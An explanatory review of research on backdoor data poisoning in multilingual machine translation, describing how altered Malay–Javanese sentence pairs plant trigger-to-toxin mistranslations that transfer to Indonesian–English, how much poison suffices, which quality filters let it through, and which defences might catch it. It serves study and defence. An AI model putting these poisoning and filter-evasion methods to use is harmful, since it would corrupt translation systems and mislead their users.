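# Backdoors planted in low-resource language pairs and their transfer across multilingual machine translation

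## What is a translation backdoor, and why plant it in a low-resource language?

Machine translation systems learn from parallel text, which matches sentences in one language with their translations in another. Developers long built a separate model for each language pair (a source and a target language, in that order), such as Indonesian to English. Many now train one multilingual model that covers all the pairs. Low-resource languages, which have little training text and few tools or people to check it, gain the most from this because the model can apply what it learns from languages with more text. Software collects most of the training text from the web, in quantities too large for people to read.

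That creates an opening for data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to make a model misbehave. *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that altered sentences in one low-resource language pair can make a model mistranslate chosen words in a high-resource pair whose own data is unaltered.

### One model for many pairs

The model in that experiment translated between English, Indonesian, Malay, Javanese, Tagalog and Tamil, for a total of thirty language pairs. Its developers merged the data for all the pairs, attached a language tag to each sentence, and split the text into words and word fragments from a shared vocabulary of 256,000 items. Malay and Indonesian are closely related, so their sentences often split into the same fragments. The languages also share the model's parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during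 training. One encoder processes source sentences in every language, and one decoder produces every translation.

Training searches for the parameters θ that satisfy

θ̂ = argmax_θ Σ_(i,j) Σ_((x,y) ∈ D_ij) log P(y | x; θ)

Here D_ij is the collection of sentence pairs from language i to language j, x is a source sentence, y is its translation in the data, and P(y | x; θ) is the probability the model gives to y given x. Training chooses the parameters θ that maximize the sum of the log-probabilities of all the translations in the training data, across every language pair. To translate a new sentence, the model searches for the y with the highest probability under those parameters.

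The formula has no term for whether y is a good translation, so an altered sentence pair counts as much as an unaltered one. Because all language pairs share the same parameters θ, an adjustment that fits the Malay-to-Javanese data better can also change the model's English output.

In practice, training also oversamples small language pairs. Wang and colleagues drew their training examples with a "temperature" of 1.5, a common way to keep large languages from crowding out small ones. At that setting, a pair with a thousandth as many sentences as another supplies about a hundredth as many training examples, so each of its sentences appears about ten times as often.

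### Trigger, toxin and the two pairs

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or sentence. In translation, the behaviour is a wrong word or phrase in the output, known in this literature as the toxin. In an example from Wang and colleagues, altered Malay to Javanese data makes "Einstein" in an Indonesian sentence come out in English as "Dopey Einstein". "Einstein" is the trigger and "Dopey" is the toxin. Malay to Javanese is the poisoned pair (the paper's term is "injected language pair"), and Indonesian to English is the target pair, which the attacker wants to affect.

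Malay to English has the same source language as the poisoned pair, Malay to Javanese, and Indonesian to Javanese has the same target language. Indonesian to English shares neither, and Wang and colleagues call this the most challenging setting. The two pairs are still related, though, because Malay and Indonesian share much of their vocabulary.

A backdoor is only useful to an attacker if the model otherwise works. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, give the example of a model that translates the German for "help refugees" as "stop refugees" in English. The model translates both "help" and "refugees" correctly in other sentences, so a developer who tried ordinary test sentences would see nothing wrong.

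### What the attacker can and cannot reach

The attacker in this research is an outsider. Xu and colleagues assume that this person does not know the model's design or parameters, has no part in training, and cannot directly edit or add to the training set. The attacker can, however, publish text on the web, some of which a developer may later collect. In the multilingual attack, the attacker also cannot reach the target language pair's data.

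The altered text has to get from a web page into a training set, and Xu and colleagues tested part of that process. They placed altered German–English sentence pairs in copies of 48 bilingual news pages and ran Bitextor, the mining software behind a large public corpus, with a strict quality filter. On average, 35% of the altered pairs passed, compared with 42% of unaltered ones, so the filter gave little protection. However, they assumed that a crawler would already have collected the pages. In 2024, Wang and colleagues instead put their altered sentences directly into the training data and ran common filters over them separately.

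### From one pair to many

Xu and colleagues poisoned the parallel data for a model that translated only German to English. Altering 32 sentence pairs in a training set of 200,000 was enough for the attack to work at least 65% of the time. Common phrases were harder to corrupt because their many correct translations in the data competed with the altered ones. A backdoor planted in the first round of training was ineffective after the developer trained the model further on clean data.

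The next year, in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) turned to monolingual text, which developers use through back-translation. To train a German-to-English model, a developer translates English sentences into German with a reverse model and adds the resulting pairs to the training data. The reverse model sometimes drops words. If it drops an insult next to a name, the insult remains only on the English side of the pair, and the final model learns to add it when translating the name. This is how "Albert Einstein" became "reprobate Albert Einstein". Altered sentences amounting to 0.02% of the training set were enough.

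That 2021 paper already suggested that low-resource languages might be more exposed, since developers with little text tend to use whatever they can find. Its "low-resource" setting was German to English with most of the data left out, so it did not test the idea on a language that is actually low-resource.

In both studies the altered data and the damage were in the same language pair. The 2024 paper altered data in one pair and measured the damage in another. In its main experiment, the toxin appeared in an average of 13% to 20% of test translations from Indonesian to English, depending on the method. This result means that the security of a large language pair depends on the data of every small pair in the same model, so an attacker would look for the least guarded one. Wang and colleagues argue that low-resource languages are the obvious choice because few people can read the sentences,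 and defences that search for suspicious text rely on good language models, which small languages rarely have.

Their experiment does not test that argument. They acknowledge that Malay to Javanese is not a very low-resource pair, and they used it as a stand-in because training data for smaller pairs is hard to get. Finding out whether small languages really go unchecked requires looking at actual datasets, which other researchers have done.

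### How well does anyone check small languages?

The largest manual check, *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), audited 205 single-language or single-pair corpora from five widely used web collections. For each corpus, a volunteer marked about 100 random lines as correct, wrongly translated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. The volunteers were told to be lenient, so the results are closer to an upper bound on quality than to an average.

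Fifteen of the 205 samples had no correct sentences. In CCAligned, a collection of parallel text, 44 of the 65 languages audited had fewer than 50% correct sentences. English–Javanese had 5%, and Javanese is the output language of the pair poisoned in the 2024 paper. The audit leaned towards the smallest languages in each collection, so these figures do not describe web data as a whole. Counting every language equally, 29% of the CCAligned sentences were correct. Weighting the languages by size raises that figure to 54%, and raises the figure for mC4, a collection of monolingual text, from 72% to 93%. A collection's overall average mostly reflects its large languages, which helps to explain how the problem went unnoticed.

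Those collections are now several years old, but newer ones can be just as bad. In *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, Signoroni and Rychlý (June 2026) audited the text available for Lombard, a Romance language with about 3.5 million speakers in northern Italy and southern Switzerland. A native speaker read 100 of the 8.7 million Lombard–English sentence pairs listed in the NLLB collection and found 99 unusable. The sample is small, but it makes a true usable share above about 5% unlikely. In HPLT 3.0, a recent collection of monolingual text, 12% of the Lombard sample was correct, and much of the rest was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. Hand-assembled corpora were mostly clean but tiny, and the best had about 6,000 sentences.

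Lombard may be an extreme case. For *HPLT 3.0*, Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) had fluent speakers inspect their collection in 23 languages. In most of these languages, at most a few percent of the text was in the wrong language. The exceptions were Bosnian, where the estimated share was 66–75% and most of the documents were Serbian, and Asturian, where it was 19–31%, often Spanish. Most of the 23 are large languages, so the inspection covers few of the languages an attacker would consider. It does suggest that having a bigger, similar neighbour matters as well as being small. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) also reports milder problems. Its check of 50 reference pairs found an average quality of 2.94 out of 5, with severe problems in 6%. The problems were worst in Fongbe, a language of Benin, whose text came from the same NLLB collection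 as the Lombard pairs.

Automatic checks are also weak for these languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language identifiers on web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers who were mostly native speakers. GlotLID, one of the strongest, scored 96.5 out of 100 on clean, professionally translated text and 68.6 on the new web text, counting only languages it supports. Some lines kept two labels, such as Malay and Indonesian, because the compilers could not settle on one.

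Tools that grade translations do no better. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on professional translations in 41,412 language pairs, which a reliable tool should score close to 1. The best average was 0.62. Scores tended to be higher where a tool's documentation listed the target language, so a low score in a small language may reflect the tool's weak support for that language more than the quality of the translation. For Sinhala and Tamil, *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages* (Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva, 2025) used software to rank web-mined sentence pairs by how similar the two sides were in meaning. Bad pairs still reached the top of the list, in some rankings because the two sides shared numbers or web addresses. Simple rules, such as removing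 short lines and near-duplicates, fixed part of the problem.

A developer could filter more strictly, but small languages would lose much of their good data. When Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger language identifier to the noisy CCAligned corpora, the median share of correct sentences rose from 14% to 44%, but the filter also removed 77.5% of the correct sentences. Lingala went from 22,000 sentences to 3,000, probably too few to train on.

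All of this is evidence of neglect, but it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned these datasets, and the audits were not designed to find out. A volunteer told to forgive small mistakes might well pass a sentence with a single wrong word in it. Accidental noise is also a different kind of problem from planted text. A corpus that is 99% junk gives a model little to learn from, and a developer who read a hundred lines of it would probably throw it out, along with anything an attacker had put there.

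The closest thing to planted text in these audits is spam. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, October 2026) examined the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a web collection that covers more than a thousand languages. It found that 1.4 million machine-generated pages from a content farm, 5.3% of all the Slovak documents, had passed the collection's filters. The text is monolingual, and there is no sign that its makers wanted to influence a model, but it still ended up in a training corpus.

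The same study also weakens the argument that text in small languages can't be checked. An AI agent found the farm in all three runs, which cost under three dollars each, and a native speaker then confirmed this on a sample. But Slovak has five million speakers and decent tools, and a farm of 1.4 million pages is far easier to notice than a few thousand altered sentences.

People who do not speak a language can also catch many bad lines. Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the CCAligned ratings, and they agreed with speakers on whether a line was correct 79% of the time on average, and 92% of the time for Javanese. The Javanese figure is less impressive than it sounds, since a rater who rejected every line of a corpus that is 5% correct would agree 95% of the time. When raters had to sort lines into six categories, agreement on Javanese fell to 55%. Non-speakers can recognise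 a page of part numbers or a sentence in the wrong script, but it is much harder for them to spot one wrong noun in an otherwise fluent Javanese sentence.

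## How often did the mistranslations reach other language pairs, and did checks catch them?

Wang and colleagues took their training data from a 2021 research competition at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. The data contains 98.78 million sentence pairs, each usable for translation in both directions. Indonesian–English accounts for 54.08 million of them, more than half, and Malay–Javanese for 0.43 million, or 0.4%. Oversampling raises Malay–Javanese to about 1.4% of the training examples, so each of its sentence pairs appears about three times as often as average.

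Wang and colleagues used 12-layer Transformers, the usual neural network design for translation. They trained some from scratch and made others by fine-tuning (training further) a small version of M2M-100, a public translation model that covers 100 languages.

They chose eight combinations of trigger and toxin and planted them all in the same model to save computing time. The Indonesian word for "stage" was to be translated as "orphan", "slingshot" as "snowfall", "old" as "new", and "Ford" as "Tesla". For each combination, they translated 100 Wikipedia sentences containing the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of translations that contained the toxin, averaged over the combinations and over three training runs.

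### Three kinds of altered sentence

Word insertion adds the trigger to the Malay side of an unrelated sentence pair and the toxin to the Javanese side, even if this makes the sentences ungrammatical. In one example, a question about why someone won't come out has a stray "tea" in Malay and "coffee" in Javanese.

Word replacement starts from a sentence that already contains the trigger and changes only its translation. For example, the Javanese translation of "Would you like some tea?" has the word for "coffee" instead of "tea".

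Sentence insertion adds whole Indonesian–English sentence pairs, with the toxin in the English, to the Malay–Javanese data. This complicates the claim that the attack doesn't touch the target pair, because the model trains on altered Indonesian–English text labelled as Malay–Javanese, even though the Indonesian–English data itself is unchanged. With word insertion and word replacement, the toxin is an English word, but the surrounding text is Malay and Javanese.

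### How often the toxin appeared

Models trained from scratch had these attack success rates:

| Language pair | Word insertion | Word replacement | Sentence insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned pair) | 17.7% | 39.8% | 27.4% |
| Indonesian to Javanese | 22.1% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
| Malay to English | 4.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Indonesian to English (target pair) | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |

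Word replacement worked more than twice as often as word insertion in the poisoned pair, but about equally often in the target pair. In this experiment, a backdoor's success rate in the poisoned pair was a poor predictor of its success rate in the target pair.

The effect is clearly real. With all three kinds of altered data, the English translation of a Wikipedia sentence about a defeat by slingshot began "With the snowfall". The averages are harder to interpret because they come from only eight words. The three runs gave almost the same figures for Indonesian to English, with standard deviations below one percentage point, which rules out luck in training but doesn't show whether eight other words would give similar results.

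The rows also cover different words, because two of the eight triggers, the Indonesian words for "slingshot" and "religious", are not used in Malay. The rates for Malay source sentences therefore average six combinations, and those for Indonesian average eight. If those two words had each worked 55% of the time and the other six had never worked, the Indonesian rate for word insertion would still be 13.8%. Wang and colleagues do not give separate rates for the eight, but in a larger test they found that words absent from Malay worked more often.

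They also don't report how often an unpoisoned model produces the toxins. For "orphan" or "snowfall" the rate must be close to zero. It could be higher for "new", because a sentence about an old church could easily mention a new one. If a clean model used "new" in 10% of those translations, that would add a little over one point to the average, which is too little to change the conclusion. Still, the rate would have been easy to measure.

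Fine-tuned models were slightly more resistant, with lower rates in 10 of the 15 comparisons, often by less than a point. Their rates for Indonesian to English were 13.1%, 13.2% and 16.9%. With word insertion, however, the rate for Indonesian to Javanese rose from 22.1% to 27.8%. M2M-100 could already translate between these languages, so earlier training on other data gave little protection. The order of training probably matters, because the backdoor that Xu and colleagues saw disappear had clean training after it, whereas here the poisoned data came last.

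### What "less than 0.01%" refers to

The paper's best-known claim is that adding "less than 0.01%" poisoned data to a low-resource pair gives an average attack success rate of 20% in high-resource pairs.

Wang and colleagues give the total number of poisoned sentence pairs as 1,024. They may mean 1,024 for all eight combinations together, or 1,024 for each, which would make 8,192. The shares are then:

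| | 1,024 altered pairs | 8,192 altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole corpus | 0.001% | 0.008% |
| Share of the Malay–Javanese data | 0.24% | 1.9% |

Either way, "less than 0.01%" is true only for the whole corpus. In the Malay–Javanese data alone, 0.01% would be 43 sentence pairs. The larger count seems more likely, because 0.008% is close to the published figure and the paper defines the number of poisoned sentences for a given trigger and toxin.

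Someone who read 100 random lines of the Malay–Javanese text, as the volunteers did in the audits of web data, would have about a 21% chance of seeing at least one altered pair if there were 1,024 of them, and about an 85% chance if there were 8,192. The reader would still have to recognise that the pair had been altered.

The 20% rate comes only from sentence insertion in one high-resource pair, Indonesian to English. Wang and colleagues describe sentence insertion as easy to filter and "less practical". For the two kinds of altered data they consider realistic, the rate was about 13%, which is the fairer figure to quote.

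### Filters, BLEU scores and human raters

Wang and colleagues tested two filters on the Malay–Javanese data containing the altered sentences. The first used fastText to identify the language of each side of a sentence pair. The second checked whether the two sides meant the same thing. It used LASER, which converts sentences in many languages into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and CSLS, which scores how similar two lists are after correcting for sentences that resemble almost all others. Each filter dropped the 20% of sentence pairs with the lowest scores.

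A filter that could not distinguish altered sentences from genuine ones would keep 80% of both. The language filter kept 76% of the word insertions, which is barely better than chance, and 99.9% of the word replacements. The similarity filter kept 91% of the word insertions, 97% of the word replacements and almost every sentence insertion. In the last four cases, the filters kept altered sentences at a higher rate than genuine ones.

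Part of the explanation is the poor quality of the genuine data. Too few real sentences contained the triggers, so for word replacement and sentence insertion Wang and colleagues altered sentences written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. These were simpler and tidier than the noisy Malay–Javanese text. But even word insertion, which used real sentences and ignored grammar, tended to raise the similarity score. The same insertions rarely raised it in an equally small sample of Indonesian–English. This comparison is the paper's most direct evidence that small languages are easier to poison, although it covers only one pair of each size and one kind of alteration.

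Sentence insertion passed the similarity filter because its Indonesian and English halves are close translations of each other, and LASER compares meanings without regard to the language label. The language filter caught some of it but still kept 51% at this setting, a large share for text in the wrong languages. This is probably because many genuine lines also had low scores and filled much of the bottom 20%.

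Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, so the success rates after filtering are unknown. Filtering removed so few of the word-replacement sentences that this attack's success rate would probably have stayed the same. It is unclear whether the half of the sentence-insertion examples that remained would have been enough for that attack to work.

A developer might instead look for problems in the finished model, usually by measuring BLEU, which scores translations by their overlap with reference translations. With word insertion or word replacement, the scores stayed within about half a point of a clean model's, and word replacement slightly improved Malay to Javanese, perhaps because of the extra data. Sentence insertion lowered the Malay to Javanese score from 16.0 to 11.2, a large drop, but the average over all thirty language pairs stayed at 20.6 because losing 4.8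 points in one pair moves it by only 0.16. A developer would have to check each pair separately to notice the drop. Even then, BLEU can only show side effects of the poisoning, since an ordinary test set contains few sentences with the triggers.

The human evaluation adds little evidence. One native speaker of Malay and one of Indonesian each rated 50 translations from English on a ten-point scale. Accuracy fell from 7.7 to 7.6 in Malay and from 7.4 to 7.1 in Indonesian, while fluency fell slightly in Malay and rose slightly in Indonesian. With one rater per language, differences this small could easily be chance. The evaluation also covered only word insertion and included neither the poisoned pair nor the target pair.

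### Defences built for translation models

General filters score a sentence pair as a whole, so one wrong word hardly changes the score. Two earlier papers proposed defences that look for the wrong word itself. The 2024 paper dismisses these defences because low-resource languages lack good language models, but this objection applies more to one than the other.

Wang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*, clean the data before training. Their method works in three steps:

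1. An alignment program works out which words and short phrases in the two languages correspond. A trigger and its toxin show up as one such match, alongside thousands of legitimate ones.
2. For each match, the method takes a sample of the sentences that contain it and removes or replaces the phrase on the target side. A language model, here GPT-2, then scores whether each sentence has become more fluent.
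3. If most of the sentences improve, the match is suspicious, and the method discards every sentence pair that contains it.

The language model has to cover the target language of the poisoned pair. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on German to English and Czech to English, and they acknowledge that word alignment may also be less accurate where there is little parallel text.

Even in English, the method worked much better against inserted words than replaced ones. For single words inserted next to a name or noun, it cut the attack success rate from 89% to 20% in German to English and from 89% to 23% in Czech to English. For replaced words, the rate fell only from 58% to 41% and from 47% to 37%, because a sentence with the wrong noun can still be fluent. The method found about one in nine of the altered German–English pairs in the replacement test. So a better language model might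 not be enough to defend against word replacement in Javanese. But the 2024 toxins were English words in Javanese sentences, and a good Javanese model should give those a very low probability, though nobody has reported trying this.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, instead check sentences when a user asks for a translation. Their best method changes the source sentence x slightly to get x′, and translates both to get y and y′. A second model, trained on clean data to translate in the opposite direction, then estimates how likely each source sentence is given its translation. The suspicion score is

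Score(x) = (1/|x|) · |log p(x | y) − log p(x′ | y′)|

where |x| is the length of the source sentence. If y contains a toxin, it is a poor basis for recovering x, so p(x | y) is low. If the change from x to x′ happened to remove the trigger, p(x′ | y′) is normal and the gap between the two is large.

On English to German, this caught 88% to 98% of the inputs with a trigger and wrongly flagged 1% to 14% of clean ones. But the conditions were easy, because the training data contained one poisoned pair for every two clean ones and the backdoor always replaced the whole translation with the same short sentence. A single wrong word in an otherwise correct translation would change the score much less.

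Sun and colleagues describe their approach as needing no auxiliary models, but it needs a reverse translation model and clean data to train it on, though not a language model for Javanese. To protect Indonesian to English, a developer would need an English-to-Indonesian model, which could be trained on the 54 million Indonesian-English sentence pairs because the attack leaves them unaltered. The shortage of tools for small languages makes it hard to clean the poisoned pair's data, but it is much less of an obstacle to checking translations in the large pair that the attacker wants to affect.

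### Are language models for small languages still too weak?

The obstacle to cleaning the data is smaller than it was in 2024. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) released small language models for 350 languages, each trained on a single language. No such model had been publicly available for 215 of those languages. The small models predicted text better than all four larger multilingual models in the comparison on 98 of 204 test languages. In a grammar test covering 74 languages, they gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

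The 2022 defence uses its language model to judge fluency. An accuracy of 79% is modest, but the defence pools judgements over many sentences, so some of the errors would cancel out. The source of the models' own training text is a more awkward problem. Wang and colleagues thought it very unlikely in 2022 that an attacker would poison both the translation data and the language model used to check it. That is reasonable for English, but in a language with only a few sources of text, the translation data and the language model's training text may come from the same web pages.

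Large general-purpose models have improved more. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on twelve Southeast Asian languages and counted eight as low-resource, including Malay and Javanese. Trevor Cohn co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one. For translation from English, the best models, Gemini-3.7-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna, had an average error score (lower is better) of 3.5 in the low-resource languages and 2.4 in the four high-resource ones. Gemma-3-27B, an open model, scored 6.1 and 2.9. Two smaller open models did far worse in the low-resource languages, at 14.8 and 17.6, but both date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better.

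A developer who can afford a leading model can therefore have it read Javanese, and 430,000 sentence pairs is a manageable amount. But Han and colleagues did not test whether models that translate well can also spot tampering. They did find that some models confuse words across related languages. "Lawas" means "week" in Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, but "body" in the related language Cebuano, and some models solving Ilocano maths problems started discussing physical health. Han and colleagues suspect that the same could happen between Malay and Indonesian. A model that confuses words in this way could miss a planted mistranslation or flag a correct translation.

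The smallest languages still have too little text to train a model that writes grammatically. The *Goldfish* models began to produce grammatical text with training sets of about 100 megabytes, and only 166 of the 350 languages had that much. Chang and colleagues note that many of the world's languages have less than five megabytes of public text.

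## Why did the backdoor cross between languages, and where did it stop?

Every training sentence carries tags for its languages, so the model could have learned to produce the planted mistranslations only when translating from Malay to Javanese. Wang and colleagues argue that the backdoor spread because related languages share words, and because training on enough altered sentences makes a model give less weight to the tags.

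### The shared-word explanation

The model translates a source word s as t with probability p(t | s, c, l), where c is the surrounding context and l is the language tag. Malay and Indonesian both use "tua" for "old". The two languages share a vocabulary, so the model starts from the same representation of "tua" in both and relies on the tag and the context to tell the languages apart.

The altered sentences repeatedly pair "tua" with the English word "new". Each pairing strengthens the link from s to t in parameters that every language pair uses. The argument is that, with enough altered sentences, the model's output depends less on c and l, and the model also translates "tua" as "new" when the tags are Indonesian and English.

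The evidence for this is indirect, because Wang and colleagues examined only the models' translations, not their internal workings. One result from the main experiment is consistent with it: word replacement worked better than insertion in the poisoned pair but not in the target pair. Replacement puts the toxin in a natural context, and they suggest that the model then links it to that context as well as to the trigger. The context is different in the target pair, so only the link between trigger and toxin would carry over.

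Translation models sometimes ignore language tags. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model on English paired with ten other languages, then tested it on the 90 pairs without English, which it had not been trained on. On average, 29% of the translations were in the wrong language, usually English. Giving each language its own output vocabulary cut this to 5%, which suggests that shared words weaken the effect of the tag. But separating the input vocabularies as well raised the share to 84%, so less sharing doesn't always help. Following the tag is also easier for Indonesian to English, with 54 million sentence pairs from which the model can learn what the tags mean.

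Languages that share words also have more similar representations inside a model. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, compared a model's internal vectors for the same sentence in 52 source languages, all translated into English. Of ten features of the languages and their data, overlap in word fragments was the best single predictor of how similar the vectors were. Stap planted no backdoors, but the finding suggests that one is likely to cross between Malay and Indonesian.

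### Which words crossed

In a larger test of word insertion, Wang and colleagues compared seven kinds of trigger, with ten examples of each and 4,096 altered sentences. Again, it is unclear whether 4,096 is the count for each trigger or the total. The nonsense words were random strings of two to four letters, such as "ky". For numbers, the toxin changed a digit ("13" became "73") or added to the number ("4" became "4,000").

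| Trigger | Malay to Javanese (poisoned pair) | Malay to English | Malay to Indonesian | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English (target pair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, Indonesian only | – | – | – | 39.9% | 32.0% |
| Noun, shared with Malay | 84.3% | 41.5% | 24.5% | 58.2% | 19.3% |
| Adjective, Indonesian only | – | – | – | 55.5% | 19.0% |
| Adjective, shared with Malay | 60.2% | 18.7% | 3.6% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
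| Nonsense word | 90.9% | 41.4% | 37.4% | 49.9% | 10.2% |
| Number, digit replaced | 35.9% | 17.8% | 27.8% | 18.6% | 3.0% |
| Number, suffix added | 57.8% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 7.2% | 0.3% |

In Indonesian-to-English translation, the attack worked better with words found only in Indonesian than with words shared with Malay. Wang and colleagues explain that a shared word has more correct translations in the training data, which compete with the altered ones. They also argue that unfamiliar words cause larger changes to the model's parameters because they are more unexpected.

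Xu and colleagues had seen the same competition in their German–English data. When they added just 16 correct examples of a trigger, they needed about twice as many altered sentences to reach an 80% success rate.

The argument from surprise is weaker. In training, the push towards a word in the reference translation is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. For an English toxin in a Javanese sentence, p is close to zero whatever the trigger is, so familiar triggers should cause large updates too. A rare trigger may still be easier to corrupt, but probably because few clean sentences reverse the changes to its parameters, which is the competition argument again.

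The advantage of Indonesian-only words isn't consistent either. From Indonesian to Javanese, the shared nouns did better, at 58.2% against 39.9%. Each group had only ten words, and Wang and colleagues sorted them by comparing dictionary entries, a rough method. They counted "sah" ("legal") as Indonesian-only, for example, although it is also an ordinary Malay word.

The results for nonsense words are the hardest to explain. These words have almost no correct translations to compete with, and they should be the most unexpected input for the model. They had the highest rate in the poisoned pair, 90.9%, but from Indonesian to English the rate was only 10.2%, about half that for shared nouns. From Malay to English it was 41.4%. "Ky" is the same string in Indonesian and Malay, and the output is English in both cases, so the difference must come from the source-language tag and the words around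 the trigger, which the model was clearly still using.

The output language also mattered. Shared nouns triggered their English toxins in 41.5% of translations from Malay to English but 24.5% from Malay to Indonesian, where an English word is out of place. Digit replacements, which fit into any language, were the only type of attack that succeeded more often into Indonesian than into English.

Numbers crossed into English least often, probably because they look the same in most languages and the model learns to copy them. Wang and colleagues argue that replacing a digit disrupts this copying more effectively than adding a suffix. That was true in four of the five language pairs, but adding a suffix worked better in the poisoned pair.

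As in the main experiment, there are no rates from a clean model to compare with, which matters most for the lowest figures. One toxin replaced "2" with "3", and many sentences that mention a 2 also mention a 3, so the 3.0% for replaced digits could be entirely coincidental.

### A trigger in another script

Wang and colleagues also poisoned the Tamil-to-Javanese data, which has about 70,000 sentence pairs, the fewest of any language pair in the corpus. Tamil is the only one of the six languages with a non-Latin script. Most of the ten triggers were Tamil words or names written in Tamil letters, such as those for "Albert Einstein", "tea" and "vaccine". The toxins were English phrases such as "Albert Dopey Einstein" and "harmful vaccine".

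The attack success rate was about 90% from Tamil to Javanese and about 62% from Tamil into both English and Indonesian. It was low from English to Javanese and from Javanese to Indonesian, and zero from English to Indonesian.

The result was zero because the backdoor depends on particular strings of characters, and an English sentence about Einstein doesn't contain his name in Tamil letters. If the model had associated the toxin with the trigger's meaning, the English name might have produced it too.

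One trigger, the number 62, looks the same in all six languages. Wang and colleagues give two examples of this backdoor working on English or Indonesian sentences, and in both, 62 became "62,300" in the Javanese translation. Both examples are hand-picked, and Javanese is the output language of the poisoned pair. But they are what one would expect if the backdoor depends on how the trigger is spelled.

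Other research suggests that script matters. In Stap's experiments, training on many languages together improved translation from Tamil by only 3.6 BLEU points, compared with 20.1 for Bosnian, and the model's internal vectors for Tamil were unlike those for the large languages. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters activated largely separate sets of language-specific units in language models.

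The 62% rate from Tamil to English is higher than any rate from Malay to English, probably because the corpus contains little Tamil, so the triggers have few correct translations to compete with. Oversampling would strengthen this effect, since each Tamil–Javanese sentence pair appears in training almost twice as often as each Malay–Javanese one.

The translations from Tamil were also poor to begin with. The translation of a sentence about an investigation team camping in Madurai during the pandemic began "CIA team continued to stand up in the wine". A reader would have reason to distrust the whole sentence even without a toxin in it.

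### Indonesian and English words under other labels

The link that later appeared from Indonesian to English was already in the training data, under the label of a different language pair. The triggers were Indonesian words, some also used in Malay, and apart from the numbers the toxins were nearly all English. An altered sentence pair could have "katapel", the Indonesian for "slingshot", on its Malay side and "snowfall" on its Javanese side. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack poisoned neither the source language nor the target language of the affected pair, but this is truer of the data's labels than of its words.

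The model applied a link it had learned from sentences tagged as Malay and Javanese to sentences tagged as Indonesian and English, even though its Indonesian–English data was clean. This is still a real result, but it shows transfer across labels, which is narrower than transfer across languages.

To show that a mistranslation itself crosses between languages, researchers would have to plant it in real Malay and Javanese words and see whether the matching wrong word appeared in English. Wang and colleagues did not try this. The Tamil experiment comes closest, because its triggers were words that the other languages spell differently. Almost nothing crossed from those languages.

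The distinction also matters for defence, since a developer could search Javanese text for English words. That search would also turn up many harmless sentences, because the genuine Malay–Javanese data includes text from software menus, with words such as "Toolbar" and "unit-format" on the Javanese side.

### More altered sentences, other tags, other sampling

Wang and colleagues varied the number of altered sentences for ten triggers, using word insertion. The success rate rose with that number in the two pairs that translate into Javanese, Malay to Javanese and Indonesian to Javanese. In the other pairs, including Indonesian to English, it stayed at roughly 20–30%. This suggests that more poison did not make the model ignore the tags more, because that should have raised the rate from Indonesian to English too.

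This is quite different from poisoning a single language pair, where Xu and colleagues reached nearly 100% with thousands of altered sentences. It means that an attacker gains little in the target pair by adding more altered sentences, and that a filter that removed half of them might make no difference there.

The sampling results support the same conclusion. Uniform sampling gave the highest success rate from Malay to Javanese and from Malay to English, but the lowest from Indonesian to English. Wang and colleagues do not define uniform sampling. If it means drawing equally from every language pair, Malay–Javanese would rise from about 1.4% of the training examples to 6.7%, while Indonesian–English would fall from about 36% to 6.7%. The model would see the altered sentences almost five times as often, with far fewer clean Indonesian–English sentences to counteract them, yet the backdoor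 transferred less to Indonesian–English. Changing the sampling temperature affected the success rate on the poisoned pair but made little difference on the target pair.

They also tried three ways of tagging sentences:

- **A target-language tag on the source sentence only.** This made translations into Javanese more vulnerable. Wang and colleagues think the model tied the toxin to the Javanese tag.
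- **A target-language tag on both sentences.** This lowered translation quality and did little to stop the backdoor from spreading.
- **A source-language tag on the source sentence and a target-language tag on the translation.** This gave higher success rates from Malay into English and Indonesian. They used this scheme in all their other experiments.

Their account of the tags is hard to reconcile with their main explanation, because a model that ties a toxin to a tag is not ignoring the tag. Possibly, the model first learns the link between trigger and toxin from relatively few sentences, and further examples mostly teach it to associate that link with Malay and Javanese. That would explain both the flat success rate in the target pair and the low one under uniform sampling. This is a guess, and testing it would require tracking the success rates during training or looking inside the model.

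### Limits of the experiment

These results all come from models of six languages, whereas large translation systems cover hundreds. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to train a model that size. A larger system would have more related languages for a trigger to cross between, but also more clean sentences containing the trigger, so transfer could be either stronger or weaker.

The researchers acknowledge that Malay–Javanese is only a stand-in for a truly low-resource pair. Tamil–Javanese has much less data, but Tamil's unusual script makes the pair a poor guide to other small languages, such as a relative of Indonesian written in Latin letters.

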